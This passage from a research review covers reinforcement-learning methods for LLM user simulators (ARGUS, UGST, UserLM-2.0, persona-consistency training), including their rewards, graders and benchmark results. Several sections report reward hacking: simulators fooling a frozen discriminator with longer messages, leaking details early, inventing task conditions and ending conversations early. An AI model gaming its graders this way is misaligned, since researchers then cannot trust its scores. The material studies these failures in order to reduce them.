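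A later paper by Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, gives a more direct reason for caution. They compared 24 simulators with real users of chatbots on coding and writing tasks. Every simulator looked close to the real users when they compared the text of the conversations. They then had a model describe how each user behaved, such as how they made requests, when they supplied background and how they reacted to answers, and compared those descriptions. On coding tasks, even the best simulator was almost nine times as far from real users as one group of real users was from another (a divergence of 0.246 against 0.028). The 24 did not include the simulators trained with UGST, so their performance on this test is unknown.

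## Checking each step instead of the outcome: ARGUS

The UGST reward adds up five checks, so a simulator can break a rule and make up the lost reward by advancing a task. After training, the simulator's only record of its progress is what it writes in its reasoning. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues changed both. Their simulator, ARGUS, still works from an explicit record of the goal after training, and its reward penalizes neglecting one kind of check even when the others go well. They also trained simulators with their own version of UGST, so their paper tests that method independently as well as proposing an alternative.

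### The goal as a stack

A language model first turns the brief into a profile of the customer and a list of tasks, one for each order or transaction. Each task states only what the customer ideally wants. Conditional instructions, such as "if the agent says this, do that", go into a separate pool. Another model call compares the result with the brief, and if it finds a mistake, the first model tries again, up to five times.

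The tasks then go on a stack, where only the top item is active, as in the agenda-based simulators of 2007. Ordinary program code holds the stack, and the model can change it only through four operations. PUSH puts a new item on top, POP removes the top item, MODIFY rewrites it, and WAIT leaves the stack unchanged. In the first phase of each turn, the model reads the agent's latest message and chooses operations. In the second, it receives the updated stack and writes the customer's message.

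Suppose the headphones and the jacket came in separate orders. The stack has returning the headphones on top, exchanging the jacket below it, and ending the conversation at the bottom. The customer asks to return the headphones, and the agent asks for the order number. The model PUSHes a sub-task, "give the order number", and the second phase writes a message that supplies it. On the next turn the model POPs the sub-task, because the customer has given the number, and the return is on top again.

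The agent offers store credit. This triggers a condition from the pool, so the model MODIFIES the top task to read "return the headphones, refund to the original card only" and refuses the credit in its message. The agent replies that it is processing the refund, and the model WAITs, because a promise to process something isn't enough to remove a main task. The model POPs the return only when the agent confirms that the refund has gone through, which brings the jacket to the top. Once the agent has confirmed the exchange too, only the end of the conversation remains, and the simulator writes the marker that closes it.

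The strict rule for removing main tasks addresses a weakness of progress records. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur et al., 2026) tested prompted simulators on 500 long booking tasks with ordered lists of fallback options. Without any record, Qwen3-235B carried out 72.6% of the tasks exactly as prescribed. When it kept a list of the options it had tried and those that were left, it carried out only 35.0%. The list didn't show whether the last attempt had succeeded, so in 252 of the 500 runs the simulator booked a taxi and then kept asking for the remaining car models. When the record included outcomes and the simulator also reasoned about what to do next, it reached 93.2%. The same prompt lowered the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, from 25.2% to 16.8%, which is a reason to train small models to use such a record instead of only instructing them to.

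### A reward that discourages trade-offs

The training grader in ARGUS audits the two phases separately, with ten yes-or-no checks for the stack operations and sixteen for the message. The checks cover three dimensions: soundness, faithfulness and adherence. For a message, soundness is whether it is a sensible next move that answers the agent's question, makes progress and doesn't end the conversation too soon. Faithfulness is whether its facts come from the brief or the conversation. Adherence is whether it follows the privacy rules, constraints, conditions and persona. The grader may not accept the simulator's own reasoning as evidence, so if the simulator concludes that the refund has gone through, the grader has to find the agent's confirmation.

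The score for each dimension is the share of its checks that the simulator passes. The reward is the harmonic mean of the three scores:

$$R = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{F} + \frac{1}{A}}$$

where $S$, $F$ and $A$ are the scores for soundness, faithfulness and adherence. Compare a message that scores 0.75 on all three with one that scores 1, 1 and 0.25. Their ordinary averages are both 0.75, but the harmonic mean is 0.75 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Starting from the lopsided message, a small improvement in the weak dimension raises the reward sixteen times as much as an equal improvement in a strong one would, if there were room for it.

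This protection is weaker when a message has only one fault. Of the sixteen message checks, nine cover soundness, four cover adherence and three cover faithfulness. A single failure therefore lowers the reward to 0.96 for soundness, 0.90 for adherence or 0.86 for faithfulness. An ordinary average would give similar rewards of 0.96, 0.92 and 0.89. For a simulator that already does most things right, the number of checks in each dimension affects the reward more than the choice of mean.

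### Why a random reply continues the conversation

Mehri and colleagues scored single messages added to conversations that a larger model had written. ARGUS instead trains its simulator in live conversations with an agent in *τ³-Bench*, a customer-service benchmark in the same family as *τ²-Bench*. At each step the simulator writes four alternatives, and the grader scores all of them. Zheng and colleagues then continue the conversation with one of the four picked at random, rather than the highest-scoring one.

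Random selection is meant to keep training on-policy, so that the simulator learns from the situations its current behaviour leads to. If one in five of its replies contains a mistake, 89% of ten-step conversations will include at least one mistake under random selection, just as they would in use. If the best of four replies were always used to continue the conversation, a mistake would get through only when all four had one, and fewer than 2% of conversations would include any. The simulator would then get little practice at continuing after its own mistakes.

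Zheng and colleagues cite *TreeRL* for this choice, although its method differs. In *TreeRL*, Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems by generating alternative continuations from the words where the model was least certain. They scored each step by how many of the continuations from it reached a correct answer, so they needed no separate grader. User simulation has no correct answer to check against. The nearest equivalent is whether the agent completed the task, which is a poor guide to whether the simulator behaved well.

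### Illusory success

Zheng and colleagues introduced the Composite Behavioral Score (CBS) to evaluate finished simulators. The model Qwen3-235B reads each conversation and makes twelve yes-or-no judgments in four dimensions: faithfulness, policy adherence, goal completion, and format. A conversation passes a dimension only if it passes every judgment in it. CBS is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates, so a simulator that passes three dimensions 95% of the time and the fourth 35% of the time scores 66.5%, while one that passes each dimension 80% of the time scores 80%.

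An illusory success is a conversation in which the agent completes the task even though the simulator fails at least one of the twelve judgments. Among prompted simulators without training, illusory successes made up 48.1% to 60.6% of successes for the baselines and 33.6% for ARGUS. With the largest model playing the customer, the share for ARGUS fell to 20.6%, while the baselines stayed above 40%.

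In one hotel booking, the brief tells the customer to ask for a double room in a guesthouse in the centre, and to accept any type of accommodation there if no guesthouse is free. If several options remain, the customer should ask for expensive ones, and if there are still several, should ask the agent to choose the cheapest of those. The agent finds no guesthouse and then offers two hotels, at £147 and £237, both listed as expensive. The customer immediately picks the cheaper one. The booking is correct, but the judge marks the customer down on policy adherence and goal completion for skipping the last two steps.

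The simulator made the test easier, because the agent never had to filter by price category or break the tie. But most real customers would have done the same. They could see that both hotels were expensive and which one was cheaper, so asking the agent to work this out would have been odd. CBS measures whether the simulator follows its brief, which here is different from behaving like a person.

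The rate of illusory success also includes errors that could not have helped the agent, such as leaving out or misspelling the closing marker. On Retail, the baselines made this error in 11% to 14% of conversations, compared with 1.8% for ARGUS. Constraint violations are more worrying because they include revealing information too early and accepting what the brief forbids. They occurred in 39% to 47% of baseline conversations on Retail and 21.7% of those with ARGUS.

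Comparing training data gives more direct evidence that selecting by outcome encourages shortcuts. Zheng and colleagues built imitation data for three kinds of simulator in two ways, keeping either every turn from successful conversations or only the turns that passed a step-by-step check. On Retail and MultiWOZ, checking each step gave a higher CBS in all six comparisons, though one gain was only 0.1 points, and the agent's success rate fell in four of the six. Among the turns that the outcome filter accepted but the step check rejected, they found simulators that made the task easier by leaking information early.

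### The re-test of goal-state training

The table shows results, in percentages, for simulators trained from Qwen3-8B. Plain SFT imitates a larger simulator's messages without any record of the goal. Success is the agent's task success rate.

| Simulator | Retail CBS | Retail success | MultiWOZ CBS | MultiWOZ success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 62.3 | 47.0 | 84.5 | 64.0 |
| UGST-SFT | 54.3 | 48.6 | 78.2 | 67.1 |
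| UGST-RL | 62.0 | 50.7 | 78.9 | 69.7 |
| ARGUS-SFT | 83.3 | 53.7 | 85.2 | 61.2 |
| ARGUS-RL | 85.8 | 58.6 | 87.7 | 65.4 |

On MultiWOZ, agents succeeded most often with UGST-RL, but its behaviour score was the second-lowest of the five simulators, 5.6 points below that of plain SFT. In case studies, Zheng and colleagues found that UGST-SFT achieved some of its successes by inventing task conditions.

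Still, reinforcement learning with goal states improved on its starting point, by 7.7 points of CBS on Retail and 0.7 on MultiWOZ. The comparison with plain SFT also depends on model size. With Qwen3-4B, UGST-RL scored higher than plain SFT on MultiWOZ (72.6% against 69.6%) and about the same on Retail. So these results do not show that rewarding goal states makes simulators worse than imitation does. They are consistent with Mehri and colleagues' finding that the reward helps, but the simulator it helped had scored below plain SFT before reinforcement learning.

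That poor start may be partly due to how ARGUS reimplemented UGST. ARGUS trained UGST-SFT only on conversations in which the agent succeeded, which favours shortcuts. When it selected the examples step by step, imitation alone reached 62.6% on Retail and 81.4% on MultiWOZ, both higher than UGST-RL. Its reinforcement learning stage was also short, with 25 steps and four replies per prompt, compared with 350 steps and eight replies in the original. That is roughly 1,600 prompts against 5,600, if both batch sizes count prompts. The base model, the larger model that supplied the examples, and the test tasks also differed. A better-tuned UGST might have done considerably better.

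It might still have trailed ARGUS on Retail, where the gap is more than 20 points. But little of that gap comes from reinforcement learning, which added 2.5 points to ARGUS on each dataset. ARGUS-SFT scored 81.9% on Retail even with imitation data selected by outcome, so the stack and the two-phase design seem to account for most of the lead. Some of their benefit comes simply from organising the brief. Without training, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 65.1% on Retail with an ordinary prompt, 78.0% with the structured goal and more detailed instructions, and 85.6% with the full ARGUS system.

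CBS is also a model's judgment, made using a rubric that the designers of ARGUS wrote. Both the rubric and the ARGUS reward cover grounded facts, constraints and conditional rules, so ARGUS was trained on much of what CBS measures. Five of the paper's authors labelled 90 conversations by hand, and the model's judgments agreed well with theirs overall (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). For conditional rules like those in the hotel example, agreement was only 0.50, and the human labellers agreed with each other no better (0.46).

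A second judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ranked 92% of pairs of methods the same way. However, that check covered only the prompted simulators on Retail, not the trained ones, whose behaviour is more likely to have adapted to a grader. The large Retail gap would probably remain with a different judge, but the 5.6-point gap between UGST-RL and plain SFT on MultiWOZ is less certain.

The simulator's score also depends on the agent it talks to, and Zheng and colleagues used only one agent. Teja and colleagues found that the same prompted simulator followed its instructions in 62.8% of tasks when the agent reported only which booking had succeeded or failed, and in 92.8% when the agent also repeated the details of each attempt. The simulator had relied on the agent's replies as its memory. When simulators had their own record of progress, the results ranged only from 90.6% to 96.0%. ARGUS also keeps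 its own record, so its score may depend less on the agent than the scores of simulators without one.

### Reinforcement learning or more examples

More imitation data did not raise ARGUS-SFT's CBS to the level of ARGUS-RL's. When Zheng and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 30,000 examples, CBS rose until the set reached 20,000, then levelled off and slipped slightly. ARGUS-RL also did better on faithfulness (95.6% against 90.2% for the best SFT model) and on policy adherence (82.8% against 78.3%).

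Reinforcement learning's overall advantage over SFT may be small. Combining the best SFT score on each dimension, regardless of the amount of data, gives a CBS of about 86%, compared with about 87% for reinforcement learning. The SFT data also came from 296 tasks, while the reinforcement stage used 914. If the extra SFT examples came from the same 296 tasks, SFT may have levelled off because it had no new situations to learn from. Training an SFT model on all the tasks would show how much of the advantage comes from the reward.

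Reinforcement learning did worse on goal completion, with 74.9% against 80.1%, mainly because the simulator more often ended conversations before raising everything in its brief. The reverse happened with UGST, where training brought task pursuit close to 100% but did little for the profile and the policy. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the simulator learned to leave early to avoid further penalties. That would require later penalties to count against earlier messages, but GRPO compares replies to the same prompt using only those replies' own scores.

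A simpler explanation is the way the reward is calculated. Suppose the agent has refunded the headphones and asks if there is anything else. One reply requests the jacket exchange correctly and gets 1. Another says that's all, thanks, and forgets the jacket. The grader's instructions count this fault under only one of the nine soundness checks, so the reply gets 0.96. A third asks for the exchange but volunteers a phone number (0.90), and a fourth asks for it with an invented order number (0.86). The mean is 0.93, and the advantages are about +1.29, +0.56, −0.53 and −1.32. Training makes the premature goodbye more likely, because a customer who says little has few chances to make a mistake with a larger penalty.

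Rewards for individual steps have had similar effects elsewhere. In *Stop Summation* (2025), on reasoning problems, one way of comparing step scores favoured responses with fewer steps, and in another case a model learned to reply with only "Thank you." or nothing at all. Adding a reward for verifiably correct answers helped. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained an agent to edit film trailers, with one reward for the finished edit and another from a model that judged each step. With a constant weight on the step reward, the agent's step scores kept rising while it completed fewer tasks. It reasoned too much and made redundant tool calls, the opposite of leaving early. Reducing the weight to zero partway through training gave a final score of 0.447, higher than with a constant weight or with no step reward (0.413).

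Their remedy depends on a trustworthy score for the finished work. User simulation lacks one while half of an agent's successes can be illusory. Zheng and colleagues propose adding a score for the whole conversation, such as CBS, to the reward. That would penalise ending the conversation early more heavily, but the simulator would then be trained to satisfy CBS too, so researchers would need a different test to find out whether it had improved.

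## Rewarding goal coverage and natural behaviour together: UserLM-2.0

The UGST and ARGUS rewards check a simulator's messages against the brief and the conversation, but not against the messages of real users. In October 2026, Gul and colleagues included that comparison in the reward for their simulator, UserLM-2.0, which plays people who talk to general-purpose chatbots. The reward depends on how much of the goal the simulator pursues and on how its messages are rated by a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones.

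UserLM-2.0's predecessor, UserLM-8B, learned only by imitation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained it to predict the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave UserLM-8B's opening messages an average 80% likelihood of being human, compared with 90% for real users and 3% for GPT-4o playing a user. But in coding and mathematics conversations, UserLM-8B added demands that were not in its goal at a rate of 43.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. One was that a function should be named "rabbit".

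### From imitation to whole conversations

Gul and colleagues also began with supervised fine-tuning, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a larger version of WildChat. The model learned to write each user message from a short description of the user's goal and the conversation so far, and to output a closing marker where the real user had stopped. The resulting model, UserLM-2.0-SFT, sounded fairly natural but conveyed only 76% of its sub-goals and ended only 62.5% of its conversations within the allowed number of turns.

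Reinforcement learning then used 10,000 other goals. For each one, the simulator played out eight conversations with an agent, Qwen3.5-9B, writing at most six messages in each. Training took 156 steps, which is one pass through the goals. Each conversation received a single reward:

$$R = Q\,(C + N + T)$$

$Q$ stands for quality and is either 1 or 0. It is 0 if the simulator repeats its instructions almost word for word, repeats its own earlier messages, or starts writing the agent's side of the conversation. Because $Q$ multiplies everything else, a conversation with any of these faults gets no reward. $C$ is coverage, the share of sub-goals that the training grader finds in the user's messages. $N$ is naturalness and comes from the discriminator. $T$ is a termination bonus with a weight of 0.2 that also depends on coverage, which weakens the incentive to leave early that appeared in ARGUS.

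The terms inside the brackets are added together, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Suppose a goal has four sub-goals. One conversation states all four in the opening message and gets a naturalness score of 0.1, while another never reaches the fourth sub-goal but gets 0.7 for naturalness. Leaving out the termination bonus, the first conversation's reward is 1.1 and the second's is 1.45, so GRPO would favour the one that omits part of the goal. If the discriminator had mistakenly given the first conversation 0.9 for naturalness, GRPO would favour that one instead.

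The other two graders also make mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B, which also plays the agent, judges both quality and coverage. On a small hand-labelled set, it judged quality correctly 85% of the time, and all its errors were accepting faulty conversations. The set contained equal numbers of acceptable conversations and of each type of fault, so the judge accepted roughly one in five faulty conversations. A separate rule that catches exact repetition partly compensates for this leniency.

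The coverage judge was off by 0.77 sub-goals on average. With four sub-goals, that is an error of about 0.19 in $C$, nearly as large as the whole termination bonus. The reference labels came from GPT-5.3, so the figure measures agreement with a stronger model and is weak evidence of agreement with people. Both figures also probably overstate the judges' accuracy, because Gul and colleagues tried ten versions of each judge's prompt and reported the best. An error that affects all eight conversations equally cancels out in GRPO, but if the judge credited sub-goals more readily when the user spells them out, that bias would remain and the simulator would learn to spell them out.

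### Hiding the details of the goal

A simulator that can see the list of sub-goals can easily game coverage by rewording the list and sending it as the opening message. The quality check catches near-verbatim copies but misses paraphrases, and the coverage judge then finds every sub-goal. Naous and colleagues had already noticed that a simulator with a fully specified goal repeats it.

Gul and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of each goal. The simulator gets a vague description of what the user wants, and the coverage judge gets a numbered list of sub-goals that a GPT model extracted from the real user's messages. In one example from their extraction instructions, a user asked whether allertine and antihistamines cause weight gain, and how much weight they could lose by cutting out sugar for 40 days. A simulator told only that the user wants advice about weight and medication could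 not guess those details. A second model call therefore makes the sub-goals more general, so the first question might become whether certain medicines cause weight gain.

The simulator now has no list of sub-goals to copy, so it has to work out what someone with this goal would ask. It can still raise coverage by guessing widely, for example by asking about every common cause of weight gain in case one matches a hidden sub-goal. Only the naturalness term discourages this.

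Vague goals also leave more room for invention, which the reward does not directly penalise. In its model card for UserLM-8B, Microsoft instead advises making goals as specific as possible, so that the simulator has fewer chances to make up requirements. Invention does little harm in open-ended chat, where real users also add details, but it would make a customer-service test unusable. A simulator told only to sort out two online purchases would have to invent the products, the order number and its attitude to store credit, and the invented products and order number would not be in the shop's database. Such a test has to give the simulator these details, which the simulator can then paraphrase again.

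### How the simulator beat a fixed discriminator

Hiding the list does not prevent front-loading either, because the simulator can still put everything it thinks of into its first message. When Gul and colleagues trained a simulator without the naturalness term, its messages grew steadily longer than real users' messages. This is consistent with front-loading, but padding could also explain it.

The naturalness term is meant to prevent this. The discriminator is ModernBERT-Large, a text classifier with 395 million parameters, compared with the simulator's 8 billion. It learns to tell real conversations from simulated ones, using one of each for every training goal. Its input includes the vague goal and all the user's messages but none of the agent's replies. If the replies were included, it could identify every simulated conversation from the agent's style, and the simulator would learn nothing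 about users.

Gul and colleagues first trained the discriminator only once, before reinforcement learning. Within 75 steps, the simulator had learned to fool it by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns. The simulator's conversations settled into a narrow range of lengths, and the discriminator consistently rated them as real, although new detectors identified nearly all of them as simulated.

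Researchers training ordinary assistants have seen the same exploit. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5, with a discriminator as the reward. The model began to exploit a frozen discriminator after about 300 steps, with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, but the researchers saw no such exploit over thousands of steps when they kept training the discriminator. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) found that training against a frozen discriminator raised the model's average response from 574 to 1,480 tokens, though the expert examples it was meant to imitate averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator usually rated the model's responses as more expert than the experts' own. Regularly refitting the discriminator kept the average near 648 tokens.

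A little mathematics shows why freezing causes this. If a discriminator learns perfectly from equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, its estimate satisfies

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid y)}{1-P(\text{real}\mid y)} = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is how often real users produce conversation $y$ and $q(y)$ is how often the simulator does. The score is therefore high for whatever the simulator does too rarely, and it is accurate only for the simulator that supplied the training examples.

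Suppose 30% of real users open with a long message, but the simulator does so only 10% of the time. The discriminator scores long openings 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 and short ones 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9) = 0.44. Reinforcement learning therefore makes long openings more common, which is an improvement until they reach 30%. A frozen discriminator still scores them 0.75 beyond that point, so the simulator eventually opens with a long message every time. A discriminator retrained on that simulator would score long openings only 0.23.

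### Retraining every 25 steps

In the final method, Gul and colleagues retrain the discriminator every 25 steps. Half of its new training data uses goals from the latest 25 steps, and the other half comes from earlier in training. Without the older data, the discriminator can stop detecting an exploit that the simulator has dropped, and the simulator can then return to it.

In the example of long openings, suppose half of the simulated conversations come from the original simulator and half from the one that always opens with a long message. Long openings then make up 55% of the simulated data, and the discriminator scores them 0.35 and short ones 0.61. The reward still favours short openings, but the gap is smaller than with recent data alone (0.23 for long and 1 for short), so the simulator is less likely to overshoot towards short openings.

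Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of mixing on assistants in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, comparing training with and without older examples while keeping the amount of discriminator training the same. Adding the older examples improved the trained assistants' scores by one to two percentage points on average and reduced the number of times the discriminator fell below chance from six to one. Gul and colleagues did not run that comparison for user simulators, so the older half's contribution to UserLM-2.0 is unknown.

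The UserLM-2.0 paper tested every saved discriminator on conversations from every stage of training. The simulator generally fooled the discriminators it had already trained against, including the older ones, but each retrained discriminator could recognise conversations from earlier stages. The simulator's message lengths and turn counts also stayed close to those of real users, and when they drifted, training corrected them.

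Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) had already used this kind of adversarial training to produce realistic simulated users of a mental-health support system, alternating between improving the simulator and improving its discriminator. Updating the discriminator during training does not rule out reward hacking, however. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on a new form of hacking that is harder to see. Detecting it requires a test from outside the training loop.

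### What each reward produced

Gul and colleagues scored the trained simulators on 2,000 new goals, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the test grader for coverage. They measured naturalness with three detectors. The specific detector is a discriminator trained from scratch on conversations from the simulator being tested. The general detector was trained on conversations from several simulators. The third detector, Pangram, was not used in training. A conversation passes if at least one detector classifies it as human. It is valid if it passes and also meets the criteria for quality, coverage and termination.

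The table gives the results as percentages. The three detector columns show average scores, where higher means more like a real user.

| Training | Coverage | Ended | Specific | General | Pangram | Pass | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 76.0 | 62.5 | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| RL, fixed discriminator | 88.7 | 73.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| RL, judge gives a rating | 91.6 | 80.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
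| RL, judge compares with a real user | 92.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.1 | 24.5 | 7.0 |
| RL, no naturalness reward | 90.4 | 56.2 | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 42.0 | 20.7 |
| RL, no coverage or termination reward | 89.8 | 30.3 | 2.7 | 15.3 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 19.0 |
| RL, no termination reward | 90.4 | 32.6 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 68.7 | 71.0 | 18.1 |
| RL, full reward (UserLM-2.0) | 88.0 | 82.8 | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8 | 46.2 |

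Training for the goal without a naturalness reward lowered the pass rate from 68.2% to 42.0%, which supports the worry that goal-completion rewards make a simulator less like a person. Adding a poor naturalness reward lowered it further, to 11.3% with the fixed discriminator, 14.0% with a language model that rated naturalness from 1 to 5, and 24.5% with a judge that tried to pick the real user out of a pair. The simulators trained with judges averaged up to 400 words per message.

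Gul and colleagues conclude that language models are not effective judges of naturalness. Their evidence comes from one fairly small judge, Qwen3.5-9B, with a handful of examples in its prompt. Its ratings were off by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, and it identified the real user in only 71% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A stronger judge might do better, and Wang and colleagues use this kind of pairwise comparison as the main reward for their simulator. Still, the result shows that a naturalness reward can be better than chance at first and yet be worse than having none.

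The two runs without a termination reward differed only in whether the reward included goal coverage, and they ended with almost the same coverage (90.4% with the coverage reward, 89.8% without) and validity. This is probably because, as Gul and colleagues point out, the discriminator is given the goal and real conversations always carry it out, so a simulator that ignores its goal is easy to recognise as fake.

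That comparison slightly favours the run without the coverage term. The researchers normally chose a checkpoint with at least 85% coverage according to the training grader, but none of this run's checkpoints reached that level, so they chose between the two that came closest. Still, the termination bonus, which can add at most 0.2, seems to have mattered more than the coverage term. Without the bonus, the share of conversations that ended properly fell from 82.8% to 32.6%, and validity fell by more than half.

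### Valid conversations and harder goals

UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time. The best earlier simulator, SFTUser-14B, managed 14.1%, and GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted to play a user, managed 6.7%. Much of the lead comes from imitation, since UserLM-2.0-SFT, the model before reinforcement learning, already reached 27.8%. Training on the dataset that the tests draw on also gave it an advantage over some competitors. Reinforcement learning added 18.4 points, mostly by making the simulator cover more of its goal, make fewer quality errors and end conversations properly.

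Only 80.2% of real conversations were valid, mainly because 12% failed the quality check. A third of user messages in the real conversations only restated sub-goals the user had already raised. The quality check is meant to catch a malfunctioning model, but it also counts against some genuine human behaviour, such as this repetition.

Validity fell steeply as goals became more complex:

| Sub-goals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
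|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8B | 50 | 28 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| UserLM-2.0-SFT | 85 | 58 | 24 | 15 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 91 | 74 | 50 | 32 | 37 | 24 | 13 |
| Real users | 88 | 90 | 76 | 68 | 82 | 79 | 82 |

With one sub-goal, UserLM-2.0 scored slightly higher than real users, but with seven it was valid in only about one conversation in eight. The average of 46.2% therefore depends on the mix of goals in the test, which Gul and colleagues balanced across levels of complexity. The limit of six messages probably adds to the decline, because a simulator with seven sub-goals has to combine at least two of them in one message. UserLM-2.0 failed to finish a third of these conversations. For an agent test with long briefs, the right-hand side of the table is more relevant than the average.

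Conversation pacing improved more clearly. UserLM-2.0 disclosed less of the goal at the start than prompted assistants did and came closest to the pattern of real users, who convey 56% of their goal in the first message. It reached 90% coverage by the end of the conversation, compared with 80% for UserLM-2.0-SFT. Messages that only repeated earlier sub-goals made up 33.0% of its messages and 33.3% of real users'. Only 4.3% of its messages conveyed no sub-goal, compared with 18.6% for UserLM-2.0-SFT and 6.9% for real users.

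### Whether naturalness survived

Gul and colleagues write that reinforcement learning greatly improved how well the simulator kept to its task without making it less natural. The pass rate, which rose from 68.2% to 71.8%, supports this, but a conversation passes if it fools any one of the three detectors. Between SFT and the end of reinforcement learning, the average score from the specific detector fell from 25.3 to 9.4, and the general detector's fell from 50.7 to 36.1. Only Pangram's rose, from 50.7 to 59.2. If passing had required fooling the specific detector, UserLM-2.0's pass rate would probably have been much lower after reinforcement learning than before it.

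Harder goals don't explain the fall, because the specific detector's score also dropped from 45 to 23 with a single sub-goal, where both versions do well on the task. The fall also fits what happened during training, when each retrained discriminator could recognise the simulator's earlier conversations. The specific detector is much like another retrained discriminator. After 156 steps, the simulator had learned to fool the discriminators it had trained against, but a new one could still identify it easily.

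Pangram's verdict deserves some trust because the simulator never trained against it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 human-written control pages, so it rarely mistakes ordinary human prose for AI text. User messages are a less typical kind of text, and real conversations got an average score of only 85.1 from Pangram, perhaps because some users paste in AI-written passages. Many messages are also very short, and Pangram requires at least 50 words to make a prediction, as Masrour explains in *why does pangram have a minimum word count*.

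A more serious limitation is that detectors like Pangram are trained mainly on AI assistants' writing, as Naous and colleagues noted, so a higher Pangram score may mean only that a simulator sounds less like an assistant. For example, the simulator trained without coverage or termination rewards scored 78.8 on Pangram, not far below real users, but 2.7 on the specific detector, which was trained on its conversations and could nearly always identify it. This simulator still had the highest pass rate of all the simulators, 81.2%.

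The specific detector has the opposite weakness. It can identify a simulator from one small but consistent habit that would make no difference to an agent, such as always ending on the same number of turns. Its low score shows that UserLM-2.0 is recognisable, but not how much it behaves differently from real users. Some of the remaining difference can be measured without a detector. Real users used a median of 34 words per sub-goal, compared with 54 for UserLM-2.0-SFT and 59 for UserLM-2.0. An agent tested with UserLM-2.0 therefore gets wordier explanations of what the user wants than most people would give, and reinforcement learning made this slightly worse.

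## Adding rewards for persona and strategy

The discriminator behind UserLM-2.0 compares a simulator with users in general. Some applications need the simulator to play a particular person, such as a patient with depression for training counsellors, a student who learns best by discussion, or a customer who distrusts salespeople. UGST devoted one check in five to the customer's profile, and on MultiWOZ Challenge both simulators scored lower on profile after training than before. Three other teams gave a larger share of the reward to the user's persona, or to how well the user resists pressure from the agent.

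### Consistency with a persona

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play a chat partner, a student and a patient in therapy. Without this training, models tend to drift out of such roles. For example, a simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a few turns.

The paper defines three measures of consistency. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the simulator's messages that fit the persona in its prompt. Line-to-line consistency is the share that don't contradict any of its earlier messages. For the third measure, the simulator answers multiple-choice questions about its persona during the conversation. Any of the three could serve as a reward, but the training experiment used only the first.

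Rewarding line-to-line consistency would have been risky because, once a simulator had strayed from its persona, the reward would favour keeping to the new story over returning to the persona. As conversations grew longer, two of the untrained models strayed further from their personas but became more consistent with their own earlier messages. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest this is because out-of-character messages generally agree with each other. In one conversation, the simulator was supposed to play Ethan, who works on sustainability at a Wisconsin brewery. It instead introduced him as a search-and-rescue worker from the Pacific Northwest and kept to that story.

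The prompt-to-line judge marked Ethan's first two messages as contradictions but passed three more about the same invented career, because each of those three would suit someone who loves nature. The judge evaluates one message at a time, without the rest of the conversation.

During training, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each message 1 if it fitted the persona and 0 if it didn't. These scores were the reward for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies. KTO is an alternative that learns from a fixed set of messages labelled good or bad. Both PPO and KTO started from the SFT model. The table shows the percentage of messages in new conversations that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged consistent.

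| Role | Untrained | SFT | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 61.9 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 98.1 |
| Student | 82.4 | 82.6 | 58.5 | 99.4 |
| Patient | 65.7 | 56.1 | 33.9 | 90.4 |

Imitation alone produced almost all of the gain for the chat partner, while PPO produced the gain for the student and the patient. KTO did worse than no training in those two roles, even though its labels came from the same consistency scores, so practice in live conversations may matter as much as the reward.

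The judge agreed with people on 75% to 90% of prompt-to-line verdicts, depending on the role. People agreed with each other on only 71% to 75%, so a simulator has no precise standard of "in character" to meet.

One of the paper's examples shows how a consistent simulated patient can be unlike a real one. Henry is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind humour. After he deflects several times, the therapist asks what he is afraid of, and he admits he fears people will find out he isn't as put together as he pretends. The judge marked this as inconsistent with his persona. But getting a guarded man to admit something like that is a large part of what therapy is for, and a trainee counsellor has nothing to work towards if the simulated Henry never does. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes like this.

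After training, GPT-4o-mini rated the simulated patient at 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness, well below its ratings for the other two roles. There are no ratings from before training, so the reward may not be the cause.

### Reasoning and resistance to pressure

*UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that simulated users give in too easily. In the shop example, such a customer would accept store credit because the agent asked twice. The simulator comes from the Chinese company Meituan and is unrelated to UserLM-2.0.

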